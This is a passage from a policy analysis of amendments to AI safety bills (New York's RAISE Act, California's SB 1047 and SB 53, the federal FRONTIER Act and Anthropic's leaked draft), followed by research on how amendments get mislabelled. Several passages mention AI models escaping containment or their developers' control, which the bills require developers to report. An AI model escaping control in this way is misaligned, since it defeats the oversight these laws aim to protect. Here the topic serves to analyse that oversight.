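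The argument for matching California's law doesn't extend to everything that Hochul copied from it. A company that obeys the law pays no fines, so a difference in maximum fines adds nothing to its compliance costs. New York's release ban would not have conflicted with any duty in California either, since a developer could follow both laws by keeping a dangerous model off the market. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the local industry lobby, had preferred some of the RAISE wording to SB 53, though the group declined to comment. But Axios reported that other AI companies had asked for a text closer to California's.

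The more New York's act resembles California's, the less it adds. New Yorkers can already read the frameworks that SB 53 makes companies publish online. Lapowsky points out that a pure copy would mainly have let a second attorney general punish violations, and one of her sources saw little difference between signing a copy and vetoing the bill. That underestimates the second enforcer, who would matter if California's attorney general were slow to act or its legislature repealed SB 53. But most of what the final act adds comes from its departures from California's.

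### What a veto threat is worth

Supporters of a passage concession say the bill would have failed without it. To judge that claim, a reviewer needs to know who demanded the change, whether they would otherwise have blocked the bill, and what they promised in return.

Hochul's threat was credible in some respects. Although New York's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, and the Senate had passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously, voting for a popular bill is easier than defying a governor of one's own party. Hochul was also under pressure from the industry. Leading the Future, a political group that receives money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had begun running advertisements against the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Bores had recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign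 at an event. Her spokesperson said that donations don't influence her decisions.

A veto would have been awkward for her too, because her office was publicly presenting New York as a national leader on AI and President Trump had just ordered his administration to resist state AI laws. The outcome of the bargaining is the best evidence of her limits, and it shows that the December proposal was an opening offer. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up her message as "Take it or leave it", yet by December 19 she had accepted the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and the new office. It is impossible to know whether she would also have accepted a narrower release ban.

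Suppose, for illustration, that the original bill would provide 100 units of protection, the amended one would provide 60, and the governor will certainly sign the amended one. If a veto would leave the public with no protection, legislators should accept the amendment only if the original has less than a 60% chance of becoming law. But if California's law, SB 53, already gives New Yorkers 50 of those units, the amended bill would add only 10 and the original would add 50. Legislators should then hold out unless the original's chance is below 20%. SB 53 therefore gave New York's legislators a reason to bargain harder, as did the chance to pass the bill again the next year.

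The concessions in SB 1047's August 2024 amendments did not win Governor Newsom's signature. They addressed companies' complaints about enforcement, not the objections he gave for his veto. California's procedure made this mismatch more likely, because the governor receives a finished text and can only accept or reject it. Legislators have to guess what will satisfy him unless he tells them beforehand, and Newsom is not known to have named a version that he would sign. In New York, Hochul and the legislature agreed on the changes before she signed, so lawmakers knew that she would accept their concessions.

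### A federal replacement for both states' laws

The FRONTIER Act would set a national standard in place of state rules on the same subjects. Representative Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, contrasts it with "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, calls it imperfect and only a first step.

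The U.S. House text is stronger than New York's act in several ways. It requires developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody has been hurt. Large developers need an independent audit every year, and the very largest also need continuing assessment by government-licensed evaluators. Each day of a violation counts separately, so a report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

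Other rows show losses. New York forbids any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act forbids only knowing inaccuracies in the report that accompanies a new model, so it would not cover a misleading claim in an interview. The Act would let the Commerce Department tighten the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but the department could raise and not lower the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. Officials could therefore release developers from the law as technology changed, but could not extend it to more developers, even if smaller models became dangerous.

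The clause on state law also changed. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that the June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects, namely risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it sets no date for states to regain authority over them.

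The clause's ban on "new substantive obligations" is ambiguous, and whether both states' laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, survive could depend on how a court reads "new." A court could take it to mean any obligation that federal law lacks, or only obligations that states create after the act passes. Both laws would survive under the second reading.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed this to AFP and said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which addresses many of the same issues.

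| Function | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Draft compared with FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves | Loss |
| Blocking a model | Commerce issues an order, courts review it later | Commerce must persuade a federal judge | Loss of power, gain in protection against abuse |
| Later rules | Commerce sets and updates minimum requirements | Almost none | Loss |
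| State law | Overrides rules on three subjects | Overrides the same subjects and limits states' power to suspend models | Loss |
| Security | Developers describe how they protect weights | Developers must run a security programme | Gain |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Developers must protect them | Gain |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker overall but praised its provisions on security, on models that escape containment, and on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock preferred the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information and its statement that evaluators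 work continuously. The FRONTIER Act also requires "ongoing assessment" and timely access, so the draft may improve only on the detail of these requirements. Mowshowitz condemned the draft while saying that he had not had time to read it, which makes Bullock's clause-by-clause comments better evidence.

#### Evaluators without licences

Anthropic's draft would let a laboratory pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Bullock expects evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome review. If the government can revoke an evaluator's licence, the evaluator has a reason not to compete this way. This power matters more in the FRONTIER Act because the act also protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

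Licensing has a weakness that the critics did not mention. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an evaluator begins a year after Commerce licenses one with capacity to do the work, so the duty never begins if Commerce licenses nobody. Registration avoids this problem. A bill could combine the benefits of both by writing minimum qualifications into the statute, letting evaluators who meet them start at once, and giving Commerce the power to remove bad ones.

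#### Who may stop a model

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days before any judge has considered the case. A developer can ask the department for a hearing, but courts may review the order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary makes it final.

Anthropic has reason to fear such a power. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked. The risk of abuse is therefore a real fault, even if Anthropic has its own interest in fixing it.

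Under the draft, Commerce must instead petition a federal court in Washington. This doesn't have to be slow, since the court could issue a temporary order without first notifying the developer, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He still wants the government to be able to act first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone.

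The burden of proof is a larger obstacle than the delay. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Adding that harm to the list would have no downside, even if, as a defender could argue, the court will have it in mind anyway because it can act only against an imminent catastrophe. The permitted grounds are also narrow. News reports mention biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, whereas the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

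The draft is an overbroad fix because a smaller change would protect companies from abuse. Congress could keep the immediate order but make it lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it.

Critics also objected that the draft bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which names the president and applies to any action taken because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the two texts differ less on this point than the critics implied.

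#### State powers and Anthropic's reply

Both texts would override state rules on the same three subjects. Hashim and Calvin add that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that passing it would leave people less protected than existing law does. His claim depends on how much weight one gives to the power to suspend models, which states have only begun trying to use. Mowshowitz quotes a report that eight states suing OpenAI want a court to halt further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place.

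Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He said the company would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down a model. On blocking, he wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

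Imprecise wording explains only part of the dispute. If a clause accidentally covered state shutdown rules, that would be a drafting error, and Cimino's revision could fix it. But the absence of licensing and rulemaking can't be a drafting error. Cimino said that proposals on evaluators would follow and that the company was considering how to prevent developers from seeking out lenient ones.

He also pointed to two changes that Anthropic had made after the summer's incidents. One would let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a model, and the other would require developers to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. In July, the FRONTIER Act already covered internal use and required reports on loss of control. Mowshowitz complained that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would trigger nothing under the draft because it caused too little damage. That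 is a fair objection to the blocking power, which requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't apply to the reporting duty as Cimino described it.

Bores compared the draft with Anthropic's own June framework, in which the company had said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He found the draft weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state law, including on reporting deadlines. By the June standard, he argued, it should contain no preemption. Cimino replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wanted. That is a normal way to negotiate, but it does not answer Bores's point, because the draft included preemption without the stronger measures.

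On November 5, Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. If Trahan writes the floor preemption from her November outline into the FRONTIER Act, the two proposals will differ more on state law.

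## How often critics and advocates use the wrong label, and why

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people mislabel amendments to AI bills, so any percentage a commentator offers is a guess. A count would need a record of what people claimed about each amendment and an independent judgement of what the amendment did. Political scientists have made thousands of such judgements about other kinds of law, but not to check people's claims.

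### How researchers have classified amendments

*Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, examined all 4,361 amendments proposed to 12 British government bills between 2005 and 2012. The researchers chose bills from different departments that varied in length and controversy. They recorded who proposed each amendment, how much policy substance it had and what legal effect it would have had. They also interviewed more than 120 people who had worked on the bills.

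Ministers proposed 886 of the amendments, and Parliament agreed to 839 of those. The researchers judged that 69% of government amendments had little policy substance. Of the rest, 60% followed pressure from members of Parliament outside the government. If AI bills follow the same pattern, most amendments to them make little difference to policy, and someone who called a randomly chosen amendment a weakening would usually be wrong. But people argue about the amendments that seem to matter, so the 69% figure doesn't show how often their complaints are right.

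Russell and colleagues followed proposals through several stages by linking amendments with similar effects into "strands", a method that would suit AI bills well. They grouped 4,361 amendments into 2,050 strands. Individual amendments from outside the government almost always failed. Parliament agreed to 125 of 3,475 and later overturned 99 of those, leaving 26, or about 0.7%. (The paper gives the rate as below 0.01%, apparently a slip.) The strands show that members outside the government had much more influence, because ministers often asked them to withdraw an amendment and then proposed their own version. In the bills from 2005 to 2010, these members started 107 of the 208 strands that led to a change. Without strands, a researcher studying SB 1047 might count its computing threshold as a new amendment every time a version altered it.

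The interviews are also a reason not to rely on what proposers claim in public. Opposition politicians freely admitted that they never meant some of their amendments to become law. They wanted to make a minister explain a clause, and some of the amendments would have turned the bill into nonsense.

A second researcher checked each classification, but the paper's description of its methods doesn't give the rate at which the two agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the 69% depends on who classified the amendments. Russell, Gover and Wollter (2016) used the same amendments in *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* to argue that ministers control British lawmaking less than people think.

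Researchers have also graded amendments by the European Parliament. Tsebelis, Jensen and colleagues (2001), in *Legislative Procedures in the European Union*, traced about 5,000 of them. Koenig and Poeter (2001) report that an earlier study by Tsebelis and Kalandrakis found fewer than 30% of the Parliament's amendments insignificant. This result may differ so much from the British one because British ministers were largely correcting their own drafting, while the European Parliament was changing somebody else's proposal. The two teams may also have used different standards to judge which amendments were important.

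Burns and Carter (2010), in *Is Co‐decision Good for the Environment?*, graded 727 European Parliament amendments to nine environmental laws on separate scales for importance and environmental effect, because an important amendment can leave environmental protection unchanged. Some amendments about pipes inside people's homes, for example, had large costs but no environmental effect. Burns and Carter judged that 79.5% of the amendments strengthened protection and 1.7% weakened it. They graded one law together, divided up the others and checked each other's work, but their description of the method doesn't include a statistic on how closely their grades agreed.

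Burns and Carter expected few weakening amendments, so they put them all in a single category. As a result, a two-year delay for car makers got the same grade as abolishing a whole duty would have. A study of AI bills would need finer categories for weakening amendments. The two researchers later graded all 7,094 amendments that the European Parliament adopted to 113 environmental laws over ten years (Burns and Carter, 2010, *European Parliament Environmental Amendments, 1999-2009*).

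Burns (2019), in *In the eye of the storm?*, graded whole laws instead. She compared 75 environmental proposals with the laws the EU eventually adopted and judged that five had become weaker. She found clear evidence in only one of those cases that the Parliament had asked for the weakening. Grading whole laws can hide individual changes when some weaken a law and others strengthen it. In a law on batteries, the Parliament gave cadmium batteries another year on the market but also brought mercury batteries under the rules, and Burns treated the two changes as cancelling out.

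The one case in which the Parliament asked for a weaker law shows why researchers have to test the stated reason for a change. The European Commission had proposed binding limits on two contraceptive hormones and the painkiller diclofenac in rivers and lakes. The Parliament moved all three to a watch list, which meant monitoring them without requiring governments to reduce them. Its committee argued that the science was not yet good enough to justify limits.

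The Commission's scientific advisers had supported limits for both hormones. For diclofenac, they had clear evidence that it harmed fish but little evidence about other species. Poor evidence would be a real fault in a binding limit, so the Parliament had a case for moving diclofenac to the watch list, but a much weaker case for moving the hormones. The amendment was therefore too broad under the narrower-fix test. One member argued instead that removing the drugs from waste water would cost the United Kingdom €35 billion over 20 years. The cost is a serious argument against the limits, but it does not show that they were faulty.

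### A ledger of claims

The table compares some prominent claims about SB 1047 and the RAISE Act with the text of the legislation. It is deliberately selective, so counting the verdicts would not give an error rate. Journalists tend to quote strong statements, so the table probably includes a higher share of mistaken claims than a random sample would. Each row covers one claim, because a speaker may be right about one thing and wrong about another.

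Most of the SB 1047 claims date from August 2024, when Senator Wiener announced his last large set of amendments. SC Media quoted two critics who thought the bill was still too strict: Dane Grace of the cybersecurity company Brinqa, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quoted Bruna de Castro e Silva, an AI governance specialist at the company Saidot, who thought the amendments had made the bill too lenient. The claims about the RAISE Act come from Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

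| Date | Claim | What the text shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Mowshowitz: the new threshold weakened SB 1047 | It released some developers from every duty | Right |
| June 2024 | Mowshowitz: it did so "severely" | The effect was small at first and grew as computing became cheaper | Undecidable |
| June 2024 | Mowshowitz: the bill does not apply to anyone spending far less than $100 million on a model | Operators of large computing clusters had duties even if they trained nothing | Wrong |
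| August 2024 | Grace: such rules mainly target smaller, younger entrepreneurs | Duties depended on very large computing budgets | Wrong |
| August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz: start-ups can have enough money to be covered | The bill had no exemption for young companies | Right |
| August 2024 | Eight members of Congress: academics could lose access to open models | This depended on how developers would have reacted | Undecidable |
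| August 2024 | Casado: the amendments are "window dressing" | They removed most penalties before harm | Wrong |
| August 2024 | De Castro e Silva: the bill now deals with safety only after damage | Developers still needed protocols, and courts could still act before harm | Wrong |
| August 2024 | Wiener: he had accepted "very reasonable" amendments | He gave no standard for "reasonable" | Undecidable |
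| December 2025 | Route Fifty: the RAISE Act was "watered down" | It lost its ban on releasing dangerous models and most of its maximum fine | Right |
| December 2025 | Senator Andrew Gounardes, its Senate sponsor: it is the strongest law in the country | It is stricter than SB 53 on reporting and fines but lacks whistleblower protections | Undecidable |
| December 2025 | Assemblymember Bores: it goes beyond SB 53 | It has a faster reporting deadline, higher repeat fines and a new office | Right |

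#### Small companies and universities

A university laboratory that trained a $5 million model from scratch would have had no duties under the amended SB 1047. Some start-ups would have had duties, because the final bill also covered companies that retrained a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. At Clark's 2024 estimate of $69 million for 10^26 operations, that much retraining would cost about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

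Mowshowitz wrote in early June that it was now nonsense to claim the bill would affect academics or small businesses. He was nearly right about direct duties at that point, but legislators later added the rule on retrained models. Amendments can make a claim about a bill less accurate, so anyone checking the claim needs the bill's text from the same date.

The members of Congress worried that developers would stop publishing models for fear of being held responsible, and that universities would then lose useful research tools. But Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can observe what developers would have done.

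#### How severe is "severe"?

To support his view of the threshold, Mowshowitz predicted that 10^26 operations would probably cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024. He was probably right, since Sarı's price index puts the median rent at $1.35 per chip-hour in November 2024, or about $47 million for 10^26 operations on Clark's assumptions. But he went too far in declaring the 10^26 requirement effectively dead. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 works out at $98 million per 10^26 operations, so in 2025 that developer would have reached the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds at almost the same point.

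The word "severely" is harder to check, because people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it applies. Someone who cares mainly about the largest models of 2025 would say the amendment changed little, since those models were well above both thresholds, but someone who worries about dangerous models becoming cheap by 2030 would call the same change severe.

#### One set of amendments, two opposite complaints

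Casado thought the amendments changed nothing important, while de Castro e Silva thought the same amendments undermined the principle of checking AI systems throughout their use. Both exaggerated. Casado's further claim that the amendments did not address the real criticisms of the bill was more accurate, since Newsom later objected to parts of the bill that they had not changed. But they did address other companies' complaints about perjury and the new regulator.

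The headline of *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) seems to contradict Wiener, whom the article quotes, but both can be right because a weakening amendment may be a reasonable concession to get a bill passed. The headline is accurate about the state's power to punish developers, but it omits the new duties to publish protocols and hold earlier audits.

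#### Different starting points for the RAISE Act

Route Fifty compared New York's deal with the bill the legislature passed in June, while Gounardes compared it with laws in other states. The deal was weaker than the June bill but in several respects stronger than the other states' laws, so the two descriptions do not conflict. Gounardes's claim cannot be settled because it depends on how much weight a reader gives to whistleblowers. Bores's more modest claim was right.

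Some of the improvements over California's law were small. Developers had to explain in detail how they would "handle" risks, while the governor's draft only required them to explain how they would "approach" them. Lawmakers had good reason to count this as a gain, but it makes up for much less of the lost release ban than the headline "strongest law" suggests.

#### Ordinary mistakes

Some errors can be explained without politics. SC Media gave SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but the threshold applied to the total number of operations used in training. By Clark's figures, reaching 10^26 operations in one second would take about 125 billion H100 chips, so a reader who took the article literally would conclude that the bill covered nobody. ITPro reported that civil penalties would replace criminal ones for perjury, but in the final text, a false certificate brought a civil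 penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

These look like mistakes journalists make when summarising a long legal text under a deadline, and better summaries would prevent them. Other mistakes are harder to prevent because they come from how people judge their opponents.

### Why people misjudge amendments

People often value an offer less because an opponent made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger named this *reactive devaluation* in the late 1980s. In an early test, researchers told American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons and changed only who they said had proposed it. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

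Ifat Maoz and colleagues (2002) tested the same idea with a real peace proposal written by the Israeli government. Israeli Jews rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to Palestinian negotiators.

Part of this reaction is sensible. Gorbachev would not have offered a plan he thought was bad for the Soviet Union, and a pedestrian who had only a short summary had few other clues about what the plan would do. Similarly, someone who hears only that an AI company requested an amendment has some reason to be suspicious. If that person then compares the old and new texts and finds no loss of protection, they should be less suspicious. Reactive devaluation becomes a mistake when a reader keeps discounting an amendment because of a danger its text rules out.

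People also copy the judgement of their own side. In *Party Over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) asked liberal and conservative students about a welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child about $800 a month, plus $200 for each additional child, while the harsh version paid $250 plus $50. When students didn't know the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. When they learned which party supported the plan, most followed their own party, even if they would otherwise have rejected the plan.

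The students attributed their own opinions mainly to the plan's details and their political philosophy, but they expected other people, especially opponents, to follow a party. Cohen also found that party support changed what students thought the plan would do and what moral values it expressed. The same effect could easily occur with an ambiguous clause in an AI bill. Readers who trust SB 1047's sponsors may think the old shutdown rule covers only a developer's own machines, while those who trust its opponents may think it covers every computer in the world.

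Party cues do not always outweigh policy details. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) reports experiments on health policy in which party positions influenced people, but substantial information about the policy usually influenced them at least as much. Cohen's students also had detailed information, so the amount of detail alone does not explain why the two studies' results differ. AI bills also divide people within parties. The eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom against SB 1047 were all California Democrats, like the bill's author. For many readers, the position of a company, campaign group or commentator they trust may be a stronger cue than their party's.

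A third kind of mistake can lead both sides to oppose a change that would help them both. Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec (1996), in *Lose–Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making*, combined the results of 32 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In experiments of this kind, two people negotiate over several issues, and each has a private list of how many points every option is worth to them. On some issues, the same option is best for both. Negotiators failed to notice this about half the time, and about a fifth of the time they agreed on an option that was worse for both.

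Suppose a company asks legislators to let outside laboratories test a model before the formal safety assessment. A safety group also wants more outside testing, but it assumes that anything the company wants must harm the public. It therefore opposes a legitimate fix, or demands something in return for it. Asking both sides what they want the clause to achieve, before showing them any amendment, might reveal that they agree.

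In these experiments, the researchers knew which option was best because they had written the points lists. Nobody has such a list for an AI bill, and a negotiator who suspects a hidden conflict of interest may be right. Most participants were students or passers-by, who had little to lose by being wrong. Professional lobbyists and legislative staff know much more about the text, but they have stronger reasons to prefer one reading. The experiments show how people could come to mislabel amendments, but they don't measure how often this happens in AI policy.

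### How much an industry request proves

De Castro e Silva argued that the August amendments to SB 1047 advanced the interests of big technology companies. Wiener agreed that companies had asked for many of them. Knowing who requested an amendment helps in judging whether it weakens a bill, but how much it helps depends on how often companies request weakening amendments and how often they request legitimate fixes.

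Suppose companies request 90% of weakening amendments and 60% of fixes. (These figures are invented, and for simplicity every amendment is either a weakening or a fix.) A reader who doesn't know who requested an amendment thinks the two are equally likely. Out of 100 weakenings and 100 fixes, companies would have requested 90 weakenings and 60 fixes, so the chance that a company's amendment is a weakening is 90 ÷ 150, or 60%. Learning that a company requested it raises the reader's estimate by only ten percentage points, because companies request many fixes too.

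Companies have good reason to request legitimate fixes, because their lawyers have to work out how to obey each clause and are likely to notice wrong references and impossible deadlines early. A company's request for an amendment would be stronger evidence that the amendment weakens the bill if companies rarely asked for legitimate fixes.

| Share of fixes that companies request | Chance that a requested amendment is a weakening |
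|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% |

Even odds may also be the wrong starting point. On the original figures, if only 20% of amendments are weakenings, knowing that a company requested an amendment raises the chance that it is a weakening to about 27%. If 80% are weakenings, the chance rises to about 86%.

The lack of an industry request would be stronger evidence of a fix than a request is of a weakening. In the original figures, 10 of the 100 weakenings and 40 of the 100 fixes had no company request, so an unrequested amendment has only a 20% chance of being a weakening. But readers rarely know that no company requested an amendment. For example, Wiener's office would not name the people behind SB 53's late whistleblower changes. A company may have requested an amendment even when no request is publicly known.

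Several requests for the same amendment are less informative than they seem. If three companies in one trade association sign the same letter, their signatures are evidence of a single decision. Agreement between people with opposing interests is more informative. If a safety group and a company both ask for a definition to be rewritten, the company's request is a poor reason to suspect that the change would weaken the bill.

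Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 included both weakening changes, such as fewer penalties before harm, and protective ones, such as published safety protocols. Readers therefore could not tell which kind a change was just from knowing that Anthropic had asked for it. Reading its letter was much more useful, because the company named the faults it wanted to fix and readers could look for smaller changes that would fix them.

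### A study that could measure the error rate

Researchers could measure mislabelling by collecting public claims about amendments and asking trained coders to judge the same amendments without seeing the claims. They should sample from all the claims they can find in letters, hearings, press releases and news reports, because a sample of the most famous disputes would mostly measure how often famous claims are wrong.

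They would also need drafts that predate the official record. *Reconsidering the European Parliament's Legislative Influence* (Häge and Kaeding, 2007) compared two transport laws and found that the Parliament had more influence over the one that EU bodies settled early through informal talks. Similar talks over AI bills may produce changes that never appear as formal amendments.

#### Deciding when a label is wrong

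*Where law meets data* (Ovádek, Schroeder and Zglinski, 2025), a guide to classifying legal texts, recommends defining categories by features that do not overlap and leave out nothing essential. It also warns researchers against simply borrowing lawmakers' concepts, because politicians often keep them vague to reach a compromise. Coders should therefore ignore a legislature's description of an amendment as "technical" and judge the amendment themselves. The four classes used here would need extra categories for changes that add protection or have no legal effect.

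The researchers would then need a rule for comparing everyday claims with these classes. The table gives one.

| Claim | Clean fix | Necessary trade | Overbroad fix | Pure weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It fixes a fault" | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "It only fixes a fault" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "It weakens the bill" | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| "It fixes nothing" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

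Sweeping claims, those containing "only" or "nothing", are much easier to get wrong than modest ones. The error rate will therefore depend partly on how sweeping people's claims are, and the study should report the two kinds separately. It should also record which older text each speaker was comparing the amendment with, and which purpose of the bill they had in mind, so that it does not count a different comparison as a mistake.

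#### Keeping the coders blind

Coders should not know who proposed an amendment, who supported it or what anyone called it. For the question about protection, researchers can also hide which text came first, so that coders cannot favour the amendment. The coders would see the two versions side by side in random order and say what each allows a developer to do that the other forbids.

The question about faults needs a different procedure, because coders have to know which text is allegedly faulty. They would see the alleged fault but not who alleged it. They would look for a concrete case in which the old text gives a bad result, check whether the new text fixes the problem, and try to write a smaller fix.

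Hiding names may not be enough, because a lawyer who specialises in AI will recognise SB 1047 from its $100 million threshold. Researchers could recruit experts in areas such as product safety or environmental law, who can read a statute but may not know the dispute. They could also ask each coder at the end to guess the bill and its supporters, then check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently from the rest.

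#### Measuring agreement

At least two coders should judge every amendment independently. The chapter *Concepts and Measurement in Empirical Legal Studies in EU Law* lists agreement between coders as a particular challenge when the work requires legal expertise. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the coders' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

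Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 amendments. If each calls half of the amendments weakenings, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.6, which indicates moderate agreement. If each instead calls 90 of the 100 weakenings, they would agree on about 82 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero and their 80% agreement is no better than chance.

Coders' mistakes can also look like mistakes by the public. Suppose coders judge only whether each amendment weakens a bill, and get 10% of the amendments wrong at random. Even if every public claim were correct, the measured error rate would be 10%. If the measured rate were 20%, the true rate would be about 12.5%. The researchers could estimate coder error by having a larger panel discuss some of the amendments at length, though the panel could be wrong too.

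#### How many amendments

If the true error rate is about 20%, a random sample of 100 amendments, with one claim about each, would measure it to within about eight percentage points (the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 0.078). A result of 20% would mean the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. Halving the margin would take about 400 amendments.

Some claims will be undecidable, as several in the ledger are. If 30% are, the researchers should start with about 143 amendments to reach 100 verdicts. They should also publish the undecidable share, because claims that nobody can check are a different problem from false ones.

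The sample should also come from many bills, because amendments to the same bill tend to be similar and the same few people comment on all of them. Suppose the sample had ten amendments from each of ten bills, and claims about the same bill had a correlation of 0.1. Those 100 amendments would give only about as much precision as 53 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from eight points to about eleven. With two amendments from each of fifty bills, it would stay close to eight.

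A sample of 100 would be too small to show which side makes more mistakes, unless the difference were very large. If critics of AI regulation mislabelled 20% of amendments and supporters 30%, researchers would need about 290 claims from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study could provide a first estimate of the overall rate of mislabelling. If researchers recorded who had requested each amendment, they could also replace the invented 90% and 60% with estimates.
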